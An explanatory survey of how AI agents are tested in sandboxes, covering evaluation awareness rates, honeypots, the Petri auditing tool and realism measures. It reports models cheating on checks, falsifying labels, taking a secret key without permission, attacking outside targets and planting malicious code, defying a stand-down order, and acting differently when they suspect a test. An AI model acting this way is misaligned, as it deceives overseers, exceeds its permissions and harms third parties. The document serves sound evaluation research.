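An AI agent under test needs somewhere to act as well as someone to talk to, so testers usually put it in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can safely remove duplicate payments from its accounts. The testers invent suppliers, build a mock version of the payment software, disconnect the sandbox from the internet, and make sure cancelling a payment costs nobody money.

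Each of these precautions makes the sandbox less like the company. Invented suppliers tend to be few and to have tidy records, and they never call to ask about a late payment. The imitation software may never time out, or it may give a balance that contradicts the one it gave a minute earlier. Without the internet, the agent can't look up a supplier's address.

Often a language model imitates the tools too. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether agents respect wishes that users leave unsaid, a "world model" handles every action the agent takes:

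1. It checks that the action is available on the device or object in question.
2. It checks any conditions that the scenario sets for the action.
3. It works out the result from the current state of the simulated world.
4. It updates that state.
5. It returns a response in the form that the scenario prescribes.

If the agent switches a phone to Do Not Disturb, later checks show the phone in that mode. The world model has no access to the scoring rules and is not allowed to make up feedback. This keeps the sandbox consistent, but it also means the agent faces only the difficulties the scenario's writer thought of.

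### Too simple or too easy to recognise

A sandbox can be too simple to reveal an agent's mistakes. If no two suppliers in it have similar names, the agent can't cancel the wrong one's payment, and it passes a test it might have failed with the real accounts. A sandbox can also be complicated enough but easy to recognise. An agent that notices that every supplier's email address ends in "example.com" may conclude that it is being tested and ask permission before each cancellation, which it wouldn't do at work.

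For traffic planners, the main problem is a simulation that is too simple. If a planner receives other road users as boxes on a map, their artificial look shouldn't make it drive more carefully. An overly simple sandbox can also mislead a language model, but a language model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test as well. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other, since a sandbox with 10,000 suppliers is still recognisable as a test if they all share an email domain.

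*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies how agents cope with unexpected changes in a computer system. It gives each condition one realism score, from 1 to 5, for whether it could arise in practice, and another for how faithfully the test reproduces it. For example, a full disk is a common problem, but making every command fail with the same message reproduces it badly. GPT-5.5 assigns the scores, so they reflect a language model's judgment of realism.

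Sandboxes can also contain opportunities to cheat that real work usually lacks, such as a hidden file with the expected answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret checks. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's measure of Sol's ability depends heavily on how it counts the runs that involved cheating.

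### Counting the signs of recognition

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Researchers usually look for it in the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, where it is easy to overcount. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents whose duties conflict in a simulated workplace, instructs its judge, another language model, to ignore such things as the words "test" and "scenario" when they belong to the story, a suspicion that a colleague is testing the agent, and "a test of my judgement" as a figure of speech.

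The judge also sorts the remaining cases by whether the agent only calls the situation constructed, doubts that the people in it exist, or tries to work out what the test's author wants. An agent that is trying to work out the desired answer seems most likely to change what it does.

Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested misses any recognition it doesn't write down. Asking the model whether a transcript comes from a test can overstate its awareness, because it may notice the signs only when prompted to look for them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and prompted recognition as something closer to an upper bound.

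### Reported rates in 2025 and 2026

The subject reached the general press in October 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. Anthropic had already described this in the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. System cards from 2026 give rates of such recognition for newer models.

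OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage in six environments. It also covers a simulation of ordinary programming work, described below. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises a measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice.

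| Model | Setting | What counts as awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" effort | Apollo's tests | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, "xhigh" effort | Apollo's tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated audits | Internal activity tied to a choice | 43% |
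| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automated audits | Internal activity tied to a choice | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated programming work | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated programming work | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| Several models | Real programming work | Written reasoning | 0.76% |

Only rows with the same setting and definition can be compared. In each such group, the newer model shows more awareness. The last row comes from real work, so it is a useful check on the method. The 0.76% may include misread phrases like those *Trilemma* lists, cases where a model wrongly suspected a test, and cases where OpenAI employees really were testing something.

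OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. One further increase doesn't establish that, but it makes low rates of misbehaviour harder to interpret.

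When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about whether the model is well behaved, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

### Does recognition change what a model does?

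The effect on a test result depends on how differently the model behaves when it recognises the test. Let d be the rate of misbehaviour when the model takes its situation for real, t the rate when it takes it for a test, and w the share of runs in which it takes it for a test. The measured rate is

$$m=w\,t+(1-w)\,d$$

If t and d are equal, even an obviously artificial sandbox gives the right rate for the situations it covers. If the model recognises every run as a test, the tester measures only t and learns nothing about d, however many runs there are. The earlier driving example had the same problem when the simulated drivers never made an error.

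peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed this belief directly. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat, and added one line to the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%.

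With those figures as d and t, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised half the time would give 20.5% instead of 34%. The true d may be higher, because the model could have suspected a test in some runs without the extra line. But the line may have partly served as a warning that somebody was watching, which could make a model behave better in real work too. peralice calls the result very tentative because the research took a couple of days.

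In another observation by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. A model that avoids planted opportunities to cheat may therefore still take accidental ones, although a single task isn't enough to tell how often.

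Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a real incident that began in an OpenAI test. The agents in the reproduction most often inferred that they had been given an impossible task to see whether they would make up data. The next most common guess was a test of ability or creative problem-solving. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that its ability was being tested, which led it to try inventive hacks outside the limits of its task. What a model does may therefore depend on which test it thinks it is taking. The paper accepts that awareness of being tested probably affected its results but doesn't consider it the main cause of the behaviour.

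Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 includes only cases in which recognising a test shaped a choice, but it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model reliably did so, its sandbox wouldn't need to be as realistic, so measuring how awareness of a test changes behaviour is at least as useful as measuring the awareness itself.

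Testers sometimes drop the runs in which a model mentions a test. This helps only if the remaining runs are otherwise similar to the dropped ones. A model is probably most likely to mention a test when the temptation is most blatant, so dropping those runs may leave a milder test.

### How Petri simulates a workplace

Much of the work on realism concerns Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic for testing how models behave. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. As Anthropic and Ahlqvist and colleagues describe it, an audit runs like this:

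1. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction about the kind of behaviour to look for.
2. A language model called the auditor invents a situation, writes the target model's system prompt and makes up tools for it.
3. The auditor sends messages to the target. When the target uses a tool, the auditor writes the result.
4. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another.
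5. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for misbehaviour.

The auditor therefore plays both the user and the computer system. Its habits as a user, such as the politeness discussed in the last section, may reveal the test. It may also reveal the test when playing the system, by inventing a file that no company would keep or by producing the results of a long calculation instantly.

For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that checks the auditor's behaviour for realism at every turn. The company expected these changes to reduce unspoken awareness of being tested too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

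### Comparing test transcripts with real ones

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studies a measure called the realism win rate. A model receives one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A rate of 50% means the model can't tell them apart.

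Audits of whether models cheat on programming tasks had a win rate of only 4.6%. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with, the win rate rose to 32.8%, but the targets' cheating rate did not change significantly. Recognising the audits may have had little effect on cheating in these tasks, or the improved audits may still have been recognisable enough for the targets to behave as before.

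A low win rate also doesn't prove that the target recognised the test while working. Choosing between two transcripts is easier than becoming suspicious of a single one. The judge may also identify the audit by its subject, because a conversation about concealing fraud stands out among ordinary requests even if every detail is realistic.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares three kinds of transcript to check whether the environment or the task reveals to a model that it is being tested. The first kind records AISI staff's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The second comes from the same tasks, which the researchers summarised and ran in the test environment. In the third, the test environment presents opportunities to sabotage research. The environment reveals the test if a model can distinguish the real work from the same tasks in the test environment,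 and the task reveals it if the model can distinguish those ordinary tasks from the sabotage opportunities.

A more realistic sandbox can't remove every clue that a task is a test. Many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A model with this information could reasonably infer from the task that it is being tested, however convincing the files and tools are. Testers of traffic planners don't have this problem, because they can show a planner a one-in-a-million driver without revealing the test.

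### Making the auditor more convincing

Ahlqvist and colleagues try to remove giveaways through critique refinement, in which a copy of the target model criticises the auditor. Before each move, the auditor drafts an action. The copy explains how to make it look more like real use, the auditor revises it, and another copy chooses the version that looks more real. In the main setting, four drafts each go through two rounds of revision, and the winners compete until one is left.

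Their other technique, DISH, puts the target inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders match those of real use. The table gives realism win rates for both techniques. The critique experiments used 149 seed instructions of many kinds, and the DISH experiments used 24 about programming.

| Target | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary programming audit | With DISH |
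|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In programming audits, the two techniques worked better together than either did alone. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognized more than 90% of the audits after critique refinement. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because copies of the same model chose the most convincing actions and later judged how realistic the result was.

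More realistic audits revealed different misbehaviour. In the ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 often received openly harmful requests and refused them. When the auditor hid the harm in routine work or built up to it gradually, the model often went along, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. The ordinary audits had been too simple for Sonnet 4.6, as well as too easy to recognise as tests.

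GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell instead. Much of its original score came from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been ordered to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never included that combination, and the model raised its concerns through normal channels. So greater realism can make a test harder for one model and easier for another, much as replacing IDM traffic raised some planners' scores and lowered others'.

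Revising actions for realism also made audits drift from their seed instructions, and the drift grew with the number of rounds of revision. It was worst with GPT-5.5, which took the audit's goal into account in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the realism gains for Sonnet 4.6 held up when they looked only at audits that had stayed on the subject, and they report the same for the method in general.

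30 turns with critique refinement cost as much as 235 turns of ordinary auditing. The longer audits found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. Even the most realistic branches from the longer audits of Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. A developer who wants to find faults would do better with the longer search, as long as the target doesn't adapt its behaviour to tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely do, although peralice's later result for Fable 5.2 makes that less safe to assume.

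### Tests built from real work

OpenAI used real tasks to predict how GPT-6 Astra would behave as a programming agent inside the company. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' work with Codex, its programming tool. For each one, it kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had the new model produce only the final turn. Another language model imitated the tools and could run code in a reconstruction of the employee's workspace. A monitor checked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

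GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, compared each new ending with the original and mistook the new one for the real one 42.6% of the time. That is much closer to 50% than any of the Petri results, but the tests aren't equally hard to pass. The OpenAI judge compared two endings to the same real conversation, whereas the Petri judges compared whole invented conversations with unrelated real ones.

Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour (level 3), 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be chance. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking permission, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

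Astra's rate is one severe flag in about 1,600 tasks. A hand-made set of 150 ordinary tasks would probably produce none, so real usage is valuable for its quantity as well as its realism. Real usage also includes ordinary and difficult work in the right proportions, which is what distributional realism means for traffic.

The method has some of the weaknesses of log replay. Other models wrote most of the earlier turns, so Astra starts from a position it might never have reached by itself. Misbehaviour that takes many turns to develop is unlikely to appear in a single turn. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers, so the result is better evidence about risk inside the company than outside it.

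### What realism costs

Records of real work can contain private code, names and passwords. OpenAI and AISI both used their own staff's records, which is easier to arrange than using customers' records but less representative. Summarising the tasks, as AISI did, removes some private detail and probably also some of the messy detail that made them realistic.

Connecting an agent to the live internet makes its surroundings more realistic but can spoil the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without the cheated passes, the rate was 26.1%. Threatening the models with failure reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web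 searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

Other actions would harm people outside the test. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Language models were actually simulating the whole internet, using a version of Petri, so nobody was harmed when Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It contributed malicious code to open-source projects, for example, or invented identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

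But Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. AISI is running further experiments on this. Testing Astra on real projects would answer the question directly, but could corrupt software that other people depend on.

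This risk has already materialised in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. The incident centred on hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, OpenAI's agents had recognised ExploitGym as a public test, so a model can recognise a test and still act outside it. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, and it monitors all of Astra's tool use, including during tests and training.

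OpenAI also built a safer version of the temptation by taking the hardest ExploitGym problems and planting a second, easier answer in the surrounding test system, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns that two planted services give limited evidence about other situations. Astra's reasoning in these runs also dwelt on how the test worked, mostly on whether the problem was meant to be impossible, so the result doesn't show what Astra would do with a weakness that nobody had planted.
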